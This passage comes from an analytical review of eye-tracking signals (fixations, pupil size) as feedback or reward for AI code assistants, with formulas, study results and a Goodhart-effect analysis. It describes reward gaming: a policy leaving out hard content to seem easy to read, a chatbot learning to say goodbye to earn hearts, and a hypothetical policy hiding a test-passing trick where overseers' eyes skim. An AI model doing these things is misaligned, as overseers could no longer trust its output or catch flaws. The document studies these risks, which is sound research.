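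Pupil measurements may time help well, or they may only do better than a slow signal. Giving hints at random moments would have provided a baseline. The threshold is also set relative to sitting quietly, so it may partly detect that a student is working at all. However, students with lower scores on a programming test triggered more hints (a correlation of −0.63), as expected if the measurements detect real struggle.

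### Gaze as a guide to what matters in code

Two training methods also avoid scoring outputs by gaze, but they don't use it to find trouble either. Both use the same recordings of 27 programmers reading Java and assume that programmers look longest at the parts that matter.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EyeLayer*, train models to summarise code in a sentence. They insert a small module into one layer of the model, where each token i has an internal representation hᵢ. The module predicts up to three regions that a programmer would look at, each a bell curve over the tokens, and combines them into an attention value P(i). It then changes the representation:

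h′ᵢ = hᵢ + s × P(i) × Δhᵢ

Here Δhᵢ is a learned adjustment and s sets its strength. The tokens that change the most are those a programmer would probably look at. The module learns from 625 gaze recordings, while the model learns to summarise from 16,492 code-summary pairs.

On BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a human-written summary on a scale from 0 to 100, the five models scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than the same models fine-tuned without the module. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 14.31 to 16.18. But as with GazeReward, the baseline lacks both the module and the gaze data, and no version was trained on shuffled fixations, so the gains may not come from the gaze data. The module's design does matter, since Llama reached only 14.63 with the same recordings but one bell curve instead of three.

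EyeMulator, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), leaves the architecture alone and changes how much each token counts in training. The weight of a token is

w = 1 + 1/log(f + 2) + θ

where f is the frequency of the construct and θ is the estimated probability that a programmer fixates on a token of that type. For loops, θ is 0.62. If f is 98, a loop token has a weight of 1 + 0.22 + 0.62 = 1.84, so an error there costs almost twice as much as it would in ordinary training. A smaller loss term treats the tokens on a simulated gaze path as preferred to the rest. This comes closer to a reward, but it ranks tokens within one given text and never compares two outputs.

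The weighted models beat their baselines in all 36 combinations of six models, three tasks and two amounts of training data. With the full data, translation from Java to C# improved by 3.1 to 6.0 points and code completion by 3.2 to 25.5. But these results are from selected best runs, and in both tasks an output also counts as correct if it contains the right answer or is part of it. Some of the largest gains could therefore come from changes in output length.

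EyeMulator does have the control that most of this literature lacks, a version with random weights.

| Model and task | Without gaze | Random weights | Gaze-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, completion | 81.94 | 84.37 | 85.13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, translation | 24.13 | 52.44 | 65.66 |
| StarCoder, translation | 21.11 | 51.74 | 64.97 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, summaries | 22.81 | 30.22 | 33.92 |
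| StarCoder, summaries | 29.06 | 31.09 | 33.41 |

Random weights achieved 47 to 76% of the improvement, so that part must come from other changes to the training. Gaze-based weights did better than random ones in all five cases, which is evidence that the recordings contribute something, but how much is uncertain. The rarity term doesn't depend on fixations, and removing it hurt about as much as removing θ. The last four rows also come from earlier experiments with very weak baselines. In the final experiments, DeepSeek-Coder scored 66.87 on translation without any gaze data, though on a more lenient measure.

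Both methods have an advantage over a gaze reward, regardless of the size of these gains. With the method of Chang and colleagues, the policy's own answers can influence the recordings that later determine its score. The 27 programmers read existing code, so nothing the trained model writes can change where they looked.

### When help becomes a reward

A help system has no such protection, and it can turn into a reward without anyone deciding to train on gaze. Elfares and colleagues tracked participants' eyes again as they read the rewritten code. Fixation duration, fixation count and pupil dilation all differed significantly from those recorded on the messy version, which they took as support for their method. A company might easily use the same measures to compare ten versions of the prompt, release the one that leaves the fewest readers above the thresholds, and repeat this every month.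 After a year, the assistant would have gone through twelve rounds of selection for gaze that shows less difficulty, without a gradient or a reward model.

Such selection can't distinguish between an assistant making line eleven clear and an assistant moving the difficult logic into a helper function with a reassuring name that the reader never opens. Either change would shorten her look at the line and bring her below the thresholds. Only a question about what the code does would reveal the difference.

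Chatbots have shown this kind of side effect before. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) describes models optimised on signals from users' replies. Models optimised for conversation length tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, while those optimised for users' sentiment or reactions tended to produce fewer.

*Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (2026), a survey of datasets, suggests assessing the difficulty of model-written text by tracking readers' eyes instead of asking a person for a score. Such measurement is harmless until developers start choosing models by the result. Easier text isn't always the goal, either. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026), which steers text towards longer or shorter predicted reading times, notes that language learners need material hard enough to learn from.

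For gaze to stay useful for finding trouble, developers have to judge the help by another measure. Golrang and Sharma counted fixed bugs. They did not test whether the hints reduced mental load, which leaves a gap in the science, but counting fixed bugs is the right way to choose between versions of a help system. A company could likewise keep the version after which people catch more planted bugs, and ignore the gaze recorded after the help when comparing versions.

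The reader should also decide what the trouble was. If the programmer says that a variable name on line eleven misled her, her comment can enter the training data as ordinary feedback, and gaze is used only to prompt the question. But if people are asked only about lines they stared at, a model trained on their comments can still do well by writing errors that nobody stops to look at. Developers would also have to ask about randomly chosen lines, including ones that readers didn't pause on.

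## The case against rewarding easy reading

Critics of gaze rewards expect that a model trained to make reading easy would find ways of doing so that make its output worse. Few authors have applied this worry to gaze, so the strongest version of the argument draws on general research about proxies, most of which concerns ordinary reward models. It has three premises:

1. Measured difficulty has causes other than bad output.
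2. A policy will use whichever cause is cheapest to change.
3. Some of the cheapest changes damage the output.

Even proponents accept that reading difficulty has many causes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), who present a recent gaze reward model in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, note that readers may spread their attention differently depending on their skill, the typography and the task. The model being trained can't change a reader's skill, but it controls the layout, the vocabulary and how much content it includes. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, and it works fastest through changes that need only a small shift in the model's probabilities. Leaving out an awkward special case probably needs a much smaller shift than explaining it simply.

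Whether rewarding easy reading does damage depends on how the policy changes its text. If the policy only added white space, the reward would be useless but harmless. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect a gaze reward, but some would do much more harm than others.

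### Noise in the score

Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it, which is called the regressional Goodhart effect. Suppose a company shows each of sixteen answers to a different person and keeps the one that took the least time per word. That answer is probably clearer than average, but its reader was probably also quicker than average. Manheim and Garrabrant model the score as the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

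A short calculation shows how much it costs. Suppose the gaze score and quality both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.25. The best of sixteen random draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the answer with the best gaze score raises the score by that much. The expected gain in quality is

0.25 × 1.77 = 0.44 standard deviations

With a perfect measure, quality would have improved by the full 1.77, so noise has removed three quarters of the gain. Quality still improves, though, and choosing from more answers improves it further. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, for a gain in quality of 0.81.

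Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the score is the sum of quality X and independent noise Z, both normally distributed, then the expected quality of an answer with score x is

E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is always positive, so a higher score always predicts higher quality. This holds even with a correlation of 0.25, where the noise has fifteen times the variance of quality and the fraction is 1/16. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that this kind of Goodhart effect is the easiest to beat, and recommends using Bayes' theorem to discount the score. Discounting doesn't recover the lost improvement, but it stops developers from expecting too much of the winner.

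The result depends on the shape of the noise. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed noise produces only a very weak Goodhart effect. If extreme errors are much more common, and the noise has a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Reading times have a long tail of slow readings. A reward for short reading times would give these the lowest scores, so they would not be selected. If long looks were rewarded instead, on the idea that people linger on answers they like, the slow readings would score highest, and the winning answer might be one that a reader stared at while thinking about something else.

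### Outputs unlike those in the recordings

In an extremal Goodhart effect, optimisation leads to outputs so unusual that the score no longer measures what it did for ordinary ones. Suppose recordings of people reading ordinary code show that short functions are easier to read. A reward model might learn that shorter is always better, and the policy might then split a 40-line function into thirty tiny ones in different files. Each function would be easy to read, but hardly anyone could follow the whole program. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the learned rule was roughly right for the cases in the data but wrong beyond them.

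Spending less time on a paragraph means that the reader found it easier, but only down to a certain point, below which it means that they skipped it. No amount of data from careful readers would show where that point is.

*Embedded Agency* considers extremal effects harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation becomes stronger. An extremal effect has already appeared with predicted gaze. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, the generated text sometimes became highly repetitive when reading time was given too much weight.

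### Leaving out the hard parts

A causal Goodhart effect occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. In the simplest case that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, a teacher changes the students' grades, which teaches the students nothing. Similarly, a model that writes web pages could choose a white background, which would shrink readers' pupils, and a reward model that ignores brightness would score the smaller pupils as a sign of less mental effort.

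Readability and correctness can also go together in the recordings because easy problems tend to produce code that is both readable and correct. A policy could exploit this by solving an easier problem than the one the user set, producing readable code that does the wrong thing.

Omission is the most worrying case, because it can reduce reading difficulty and quality at the same time. A small model shows how this turns a gain into a loss. Let u be the improvement in an answer's clarity and s the amount of hard but necessary content that training removes, with both starting at zero:

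gaze score = u + s

quality = u − 0.5s

Clarity can improve by at most 1, because a given algorithm can only be explained so clearly. The amount of training sets a distance d, and the policy maximises the gaze score subject to u² + s² ≤ d².

| Distance d | Clarity u | Omission s | Gaze score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
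| 2 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.73 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.83 | 3.83 | −0.41 |

At first the policy increases clarity and omission equally, because both add the same amount to the score. Quality improves, but much less than it would under a policy that increased only clarity, which would reach a quality of 1 at d = 1. Once clarity reaches its limit at d = 1.41, every further gain in the score comes from omission. Quality returns to its starting value at d = 2.24 and then becomes negative. Developers who watched only the gaze score would see progress throughout.

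They would also have had little warning. If clarity and omission vary independently and by the same amount among ordinary answers, the correlation between gaze score and quality is 0.32, which is higher than the 0.25 in the earlier calculation, where no amount of selection did harm. A study that only measures how well gaze predicts quality in existing answers can't show whether training on gaze is safe.

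The numbers in this model are invented, and the reversal depends on two assumptions. The first is that omissions lower quality. If they did no harm, quality would level off at 1. The second is that the possible improvements in clarity run out before the possible omissions do. That seems realistic, since there is nearly always something more to leave out until the answer is empty and takes no time to read.

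### A policy that knows where people look

Adversarial Goodhart effects involve an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant name one type after a story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Readers could respond to a gaze reward similarly. If a company pays them for each answer they finish, they have a reason to skim, and skimming looks like easy reading.

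The policy could also use gaze training to hide bad code from overseers, because the training gives it information about where they look. Suppose the policy can pass a test by recognising the test's input and returning the expected result, a trick an overseer would reject if she saw it. If the policy has learned that overseers skim long configuration files, it could put the trick in one. Her eyes would move smoothly past it, and a gaze reward would then favour the code she most needed to check.

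No experiment has tested whether models learn to exploit a reward based on gaze. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their GPT-3 family models were too weak for such strategies, but they warned that their results might not hold for more capable models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that more capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards, achieving a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker agents.

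### Measured overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a policy against them. The large model's scores for the policy's output rose at first and later fell.

They described the curves with two formulas. For picking the best of n answers, the change in true quality is

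R(d) = d × (α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of sixteen gives d = 1.35. α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts it. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times that distance.

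Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n selection using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They think extremal effects are mainly responsible for the fall in quality, since normal noise alone could not cause one. In their setup, a penalty on the KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early and didn't help the policy reach a higher peak quality.

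*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. A gaze reward could also be corrected for length, the most obvious shortcut to easy reading, but other shortcuts would remain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

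√min(log M, K)

The gain is limited by the smaller of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and K, which measures how far the policy moves. Developers should therefore let the policy move further only in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on data, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. Their formula, which uses the square root of log M, fitted well, although log M itself fitted about equally well for their smallest reward models. Under the formula, 500 times as much data raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%, so collecting many more eye-tracking recordings would allow only slightly more optimisation.

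Their results also offer some support for using gaze. The same pattern persisted when they made the preferences noisy enough to change about a third of the labels, so a training signal can evidently be very noisy and still be useful. But those errors were random, whereas a reward for easy reading would consistently err towards text with less content.

This difference limits how much these curves can reassure proponents. Gao and colleagues used small reward models that were imperfect copies of the right target, and they explicitly excluded the further gap between the labels and what people actually want. A gaze reward would have both problems, because even a perfect prediction of reading time would not measure quality. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning would add β × d × log k to quality. Fresh gaze recordings could similarly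 correct a model that predicts reading times badly. They would not help if the policy had learned to shorten reading times by leaving things out, because the new recordings would also show short reading times.

It is less clear whether larger models make overoptimisation worse. Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes and found that quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a case in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion. However, the finding that capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards suggests that larger models could make the problem worse. This finding seems more relevant to a reward for easy reading, because the target itself is wrong.

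Nobody has yet measured such a curve for gaze. Lee and colleagues improved on GazeReward by spreading each word's predicted reading time over neighbouring words. This raised accuracy on existing answer pairs from 69.2% to 74.8% in one comparison, but they did not optimise a policy against their reward model. Galliamov and colleagues trained a policy with predicted gaze, but their reward came from a model trained on human preferences.

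### One input among several

Proponents can reply that every reward is a proxy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* mentions a proof that, if any policy is possible, no two reward functions are completely safe substitutes for each other unless one of them is constant. Human ratings can be exploited too, and developers use them anyway. Developers could also use gaze as one input among several and optimise it only lightly.

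The reward model of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues learns from human choices how a long look should affect the score, so the objection to rewarding easy reading doesn't apply to it directly. A policy could still exploit mistakes in the reward model, as with any other.

If developers do add easy reading as a separate term, the model of clarity and omission shows when a small weight is enough. Suppose the rest of the reward measures quality perfectly and the gaze score has weight w. The total is

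(u − 0.5s) + w(u + s) = (1 + w)u + (w − 0.5)s

Omitting hard content increases the total reward only if w, the weight on the gaze reward, is greater than 0.5. Below that, the policy improves clarity and keeps the hard content. But if the other rewards detect only a fifth of the harm from omission, the limit falls to 0.1. The safe weight therefore depends on how well raters notice missing content. Such gaps are hard to notice, and people also tend to believe statements that are easy to read. The gaze reward would be safest when the other rewards are already good, but it would also add the least in that case.

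Experiments with other signals also suggest that the weight matters. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on its ordinary task reward plus α × (0.5 − p), where α is the weight and p is the estimated probability that a person's brain activity shows a response to an error. The success rate was 22% without the brain signal, 37% with α = 0.3 and 14% with α = 0.5. At the highest weight the arm also had the fewest collisions, and Kim and colleagues think it became too cautious. The best weight is uncertain because the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points. The brain recordings came from an existing dataset, so they weren't reactions to this arm.

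*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, in which Meta trained a chatbot partly on heart emojis. Users attach these to about 0.1% of its messages. A reward model learned to predict the hearts, and training combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from users.

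| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The chatbot learned to end conversations itself. It sometimes repeated its goodbyes turn after turn at the higher weight, but Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight. They concluded that trying several weights effectively limits the problem, which supports the proponents' reply.

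Critics can also point to the table. The lower weight produced only about a third as many extra hearts as the higher weight but about 60% as many extra goodbyes, so much of the change in behaviour came before it was obvious. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues could find the goodbyes by reading replies and counting a word, but developers who reward easy reading would have to notice warnings and special cases that the model had left out.

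For future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. A developer could likewise use gaze only to choose between versions of a program that pass the same tests. The policy then couldn't increase its reward by leaving out anything the tests cover.

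## Do fixations and pupil size show where a programmer struggles?

The proposals so far assume that an overseer's eyes show where she has trouble with the code. Even the cautious version, in which gaze only prompts a question to the reader, is of little use if she lingers on the wrong lines. The closest evidence comes from program comprehension research. Since about 1990, researchers have recorded programmers' eyes, usually while the programmers worked out what a short program does. On average, people look longer at hard code and go back to it more often. This pattern is much less certain to help with a person whose eyes the system has never recorded, an unfamiliar task, or one particular line.

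### Reading code and reading prose

*How Do We Read Algorithms?* (Crosby and Stelovsky, 1990), one of the first such studies, compared how people with more and less programming experience read a short program. The experienced readers gave more attention to the complex statements, while the less experienced readers spent more time on the comments, which explain the code in ordinary English. The two groups would therefore look longest at different parts of the same program, with the beginners looking longest at what is probably the easiest part.

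In *Eye Movements in Code Reading*, Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues (2015) measured how closely readers follow the order of the text. Novices read Java programs less linearly than they read prose, and experts read the programs less linearly than novices did. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) use similar measures in *From Tokens to Structure*, including the share of eye movements that stay on the same line or go down. If a reader's fixations fall on lines 1, 2, 2, 5, 3 and 4, four of the five movements qualify, so the share is 80%.

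Experts have a good reason to jump around in code, because a program runs in a different order from the one on the page. If line fifteen uses a variable set on line eleven, a programmer who jumps back to line eleven may be confused, or may be looking up the variable as any careful reader would. A long jump back is therefore much weaker evidence of trouble with the meaning in code than in prose, where it is a fairly good sign. A reward that penalised such jumps would partly penalise code for the way experts normally read it.

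Other signs of expertise are inconsistent. Su and colleagues cite studies in which experts made shorter fixations and longer saccades than novices, and another in which experts made more fixations. If a company's overseers include both junior and senior programmers, the effect of who read which output could easily be mistaken for a difference between the outputs.

### New people and new tasks

In *Using Psycho-Physiological Measures to Assess Task Difficulty in Software Development* (2014), Begel, Fritz and colleagues tried to predict whether a programmer would find a task difficult. They recorded 15 professional programmers with an eye tracker, an EEG headset and a sensor for the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that treats each measurement as a separate piece of evidence, then labelled the tasks easy or difficult.

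| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| New developer | 64.99% | 64.58% |
| New task | 84.38% | 69.79% |

Precision is the share of tasks labelled difficult that were difficult, and recall is the share of difficult tasks that the classifier found. If a new developer worked on 100 easy and 100 difficult tasks, a classifier with the scores in the first row would flag 65 of the difficult tasks and 35 of the easy ones. With the scores in the second row, it would flag 70 difficult tasks and 13 easy ones.

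The classifier performed better with an unfamiliar task than with an unfamiliar person. A company with a small, stable team of overseers could take advantage of this by first recording each of them on tasks of known difficulty. A company that wants to learn from millions of users would usually face the conditions in the first row, where the classifier is only slightly better than chance.

Begel and colleagues improved the classifier by training it on the eye-tracking data alone, which is encouraging for the use of gaze data. A 55-second sliding window also helped. A reader makes about 200 fixations in that time, so a warning based on such a window would indicate that the programmer was struggling but little about where.

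People also differ greatly in how they look at a screen. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026), 60 computer science students each wrote two small Java programs, one with help from ChatGPT and one without, and had 20 minutes per program. The table shows how much of the variation in three eye measures the study's statistical models explained.

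| Measure | AI use and task order | The same, plus a baseline for each student |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 2% | 69% |
| Mean fixation duration | Under 1% | 55% |
| Blink rate | 4% | 40% |

A raw count of fixations therefore depends far more on the programmer than on whether they have AI help. Subtracting each person's average would remove much of the variation between programmers. It would not correct for any differences in how they react to difficulty, for example if one slows down and another starts to skim.

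*Predicting Code Comprehension* (Alakmeh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that recorded gaze contains information about comprehension. The researchers recorded the gaze of 27 people on 16 short tasks and trained a neural network that matches the sequence of fixations to the code under them. The network predicted whether people understood the code and how difficult they found it significantly better than existing methods. Combining gaze and code also worked better than using either alone.

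This is the relevant comparison for a reward model, which always has the text. If the code alone had predicted comprehension equally well, the eye tracker would have been unnecessary. Unlike synthetic gaze, these recordings could also show that one reader had understood a program and another had not. However, the network given only the code may have been a weak baseline, because it had just 16 tasks from which to learn what makes code hard. A reward model built on a large language model would start with far more knowledge of code.

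### Finding the difficult lines

Knowing that a programmer finds a file hard is less useful than knowing which part of it is to blame. Abbad-Andaloussi, Sorg and Weber (2022), in *Estimating developers' cognitive load at a fine-grained level using eye-tracking measures*, trained several machine-learning models to identify the mentally demanding fragments of a program. The best precision was 88.61%, the best recall 84.25% and the best F1 score 85.65%. F1 combines precision and recall:

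F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with both the best precision and the best recall reported would have an F1 of 86.4%, which is higher than the best F1 reported. The top figures therefore probably come from different models, and any single model performs slightly worse than the list suggests.

These scores are far above the 65% that Begel and colleagues reached for new developers, but the programs, features and labels all differ, so the gap does not show that finding a hard fragment is easier than recognising a hard task. A model can also score well by learning the habits of particular readers, so a high score shows how well the model would work for a new overseer only if the people in the test were not in the training data.

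Sorg, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2022) inferred the critical parts of a program from fixations alone. *A comparative analysis of cognitive load surrogates* (2025) compared eye-tracking features with EEG-based estimates of mental effort for separate regions of code, and described load patterns specific to particular programming constructs. Comparison with EEG is a stricter check than asking programmers how they felt, but it still measures effort rather than understanding.

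*Comprehending Python Repetition Structures* (da Costa, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what gaze can and can't locate. In the study, 32 undergraduates worked out the output of six programs of four to eight lines. Each task had two versions that did the same job. One used a `for` loop, which moves through a list or a range of numbers automatically. The other used a `while` loop, where the program must update a counter itself, recursion, where a function calls itself, or a list comprehension, which puts the whole loop on one line. Each student saw only one version of each task. The table compares medians for the part of the program that does the repeating.

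| Compared with `for` | Time | Total fixation time | Fixations | Re-reading movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `while` loop | +95% | +97% | +95% | +114% |
| Recursion | +13% | +30% | +23% | +23% |
| List comprehension | +63% | +81% | +62% | +100% |

Of these increases, only the extra time for list comprehensions was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The near doubling for `while` loops could be chance, with p-values between 0.12 and 0.15. When da Costa and colleagues pooled the three alternatives, every gaze measure differed significantly between them and the `for` loops. After a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers run many tests, only the differences in time spent on the whole program remained significant.

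The pooled figures also show that the medians are unstable. Total time on the program was 80.5% higher for the three alternatives together, more than any of the separate increases (59.5%, 13.1% and 55.2%). This can happen with medians when the tasks differ, but it makes the exact percentages a poor basis for a training signal.

The order of the fixations is more informative. In the `while` version, students kept going back to the two lines that set and update the counter. One of them said "while has all that counter stuff, I can get lost easier", which fits the recordings. But the `for` version doesn't have these two lines, and extra lines, like long words in prose, attract extra fixations even when they are easy.

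For list comprehensions, da Costa and colleagues calculated the probability that a reader's eyes would be on the same part of the program again after three movements, either between parts or within one. The probability was 52.3% for the line with the comprehension and no more than 29.7% for any part of the `for` version. They conclude that readers get stuck on the dense line. That may be true, but the line contains the loop, the condition and the result, which the `for` version spreads over several lines. A reader whose eyes moved between these three things in the same way in both versions would appear stuck only in the one with the comprehension.

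Frequent looks at one part of the code don't necessarily mean that the programmer finds it difficult. In one recursion task, five students directed 46 to 55% of their re-reading movements at the line where the function calls itself. In the easier `for` version of the same task, five others directed 67 to 71% of theirs at the two lines of the loop. Readers apparently return to the place where the computation happens, whether or not it confuses them. This pattern is useful for EyeLayer and EyeMulator, which only have to identify the parts that matter. A system meant to detect difficulty would flag these lines in both versions.

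The recordings are also too coarse to tell neighbouring lines apart. The tracker's error was about 0.6 of a line, and where fixations visibly missed the code, the researchers moved them up or down by as much as 70 pixels, which is more than one line by their own figures. Gaze can plausibly direct an overseer's attention to a loop or a function, but identifying a single line as the source of difficulty would require a better tracker or wider line spacing, and probably a question to the programmer.

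### Why difficulty can raise or lower the number of fixations

Researchers often treat a high number of fixations as a sign of effort, but it depends on two things that can change independently. If someone reads for a time T, with fixations of average length f and saccades of average length s, the number of fixations is roughly

N = T / (f + s)

Suppose a programmer reads easy code for 60 seconds, with fixations of 250 ms and saccades of 30 ms. She makes about 214 fixations. If harder code lengthens her fixations to 350 ms and takes her 90 seconds to read, she makes about 158 fixations per minute and 237 in total. The same difficulty has lowered her fixations per minute by 26% and raised her total by 11%.

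A time limit can therefore reverse the result, and so can the material on the screen. Burelli and colleagues point out that a higher count might mean that programmers explore the diagrams and code more widely, while heavy load might lower the count by narrowing attention to fewer sources. For this reason, they did not predict whether load would raise or lower the count.

In the Python study, which let students take as long as they needed, the number of fixations mostly followed the time spent. For `while` loops, total time on the program and the number of fixations both rose by 59.5%. For list comprehensions, time rose by 55.2% and fixations by 57.1%. In both cases, timing the students would have given practically the same result as counting fixations. For recursion, however, time rose by 13.1% and fixations by 26.0%.

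Time and gaze may also change without any visible effect on understanding. The students solved 75 of the 96 tasks with `for` loops and 68 of the 96 with the alternatives. This difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The experiment by Su and colleagues is a clearer case. They showed 53 people three short Java programs and analysed the gaze of 44 of them. One program appeared all at once and another character by character, as in many chatbots. The third appeared in meaningful pieces, such as the outline of a loop and then its parts. Participants made fewer but longer fixations when the code appeared gradually, and their fixations were longest when it appeared in pieces. Their quiz scores hardly differed.

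| Display | Recall score | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.66 | 4.89 |
| In meaningful pieces | 4.36 | 5.00 |
| Character by character | 4.43 | 4.93 |

A reward model trained to use long fixations as a sign of difficulty would have rated the code harder in the second and third conditions, although only the display had changed. Su and colleagues suggest that gradual display encourages deeper reading. That is possible, but readers also can't look at code that hasn't been displayed yet. They attribute the similar quiz scores to the quizzes being too easy, which is hard to judge because each quiz had seven questions and the average scores are at most five.

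The paper also makes the effects on gaze look larger than they are. It reports a "Cohen's d" of around 5 for most measures, when 0.8 is conventionally a large effect. But Su and colleagues calculated these values by dividing each coefficient by its standard error, which gives a test statistic that grows with the amount of data even if the effect stays the same. The coefficient for mean fixation duration, −0.028 on a logarithmic scale, suggests a difference of only a few per cent.

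Su and colleagues cite several earlier studies with similar results. Park and colleagues (2023) changed the background styling in a code editor, which affected where novices looked but had no significant effect on their comprehension. Two other groups also found differences in eye movements, but one found no significant difference in response time and the other found none in accuracy.

Proponents can reply to such results that someone who reaches the right answer by working harder has still had more difficulty, so gaze would show difficulty that test scores miss. This argument is convincing when the code itself differs, as with the Python loops. It doesn't work for background styling or gradual display unless researchers also show that these made the reader's work harder.

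AI assistance did not consistently change gaze. Burelli and colleagues found no significant difference in the number or length of fixations between students who had ChatGPT's help and those who didn't. Blink rate was higher with AI in the second task but not in the first. The researchers take the higher rate as a sign of reduced effort, because people tend to blink less when they read something demanding. The difference in blink rate was no longer significant when they added the students' education level to the analysis.

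Halfway through the task, blinking more was associated with a better final program for students without AI and a worse one for students with AI. Each additional unit of blink rate multiplied the odds of an above-median score by 1.45 without AI and by 0.76 with it. A single rule for turning blink rate into a reward would therefore be wrong in one of the two situations. Mean fixation duration, which many proposals rely on, had no significant relation to performance at any point in the task.

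### Pupil dilation

Pupil size seems to avoid some of these problems, because it doesn't depend directly on how much text there is. The idea of using it to measure mental effort goes back to Hess and Polt (1964), who filmed the eyes of five people doing mental arithmetic. Their pupils widened by about 11% on average for 7 × 8 and by about 22% for 16 × 23. Kahneman and Beatty (1966) had people memorise strings of three to seven digits. Their pupils widened with each digit they heard and narrowed again as they recited the string.

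Both experiments compared well-defined amounts of mental work under steady lighting, and neither required people to move their eyes across a page. Code review lacks these advantages, and the pupil's response to mental effort is small compared with its response to other things.

Light has the largest effect on pupil size. Kasneci and colleagues describe how the iris changes the size of the pupil to regulate the light entering the eye. The diameter varies from about 2 to 8 mm between bright light and darkness, while mental effort rarely changes it by more than half a millimetre. A programmer who switches from a dark editor to a white documentation page probably does so because she is confused, but the bright page could shrink her pupils by much more than the mental effort widens them.

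The response is also slow. Hoeks and Levelt (1993) estimated how the pupil reacts to a brief moment of attention and described the response with the formula

h(t) = t^10.1 × exp(−10.1 × t / 930)

where t is the time in milliseconds. The following values give the response as a share of its maximum.

| Time after the moment of effort | Response |
|---|---|
| 300 ms | 1% |
| 500 ms | 20% |
| 930 ms | 100% |
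| 1,500 ms | 26% |
| 2,000 ms | 2% |

The pupil may begin to react after about 200 ms, as Golrang and Sharma say, but it takes most of a second to reach its widest point. By then the eyes have usually made another three or four fixations. If a programmer reads a puzzling expression at the end of line eleven and continues, her pupils may be widest when she is on line twelve. Software can shift the signal back by about a second, or estimate which moments of effort would together produce the recorded curve. The second method assumes that pupil responses have the same shape for every person and add together, which is at best roughly true.

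Gaze angle also causes error, because the apparent width of the pupil is roughly its real width times the cosine of the angle from which the camera sees it. The laptop screen in the Python study was 31 cm wide and 50 to 60 cm from the student. Looking from the middle to the edge turns the eye by about 16 degrees, which makes a 4 mm pupil appear about 0.15 mm narrower. This is more than the 0.1 mm that GazeCopilot treats as a sign of high mental effort.

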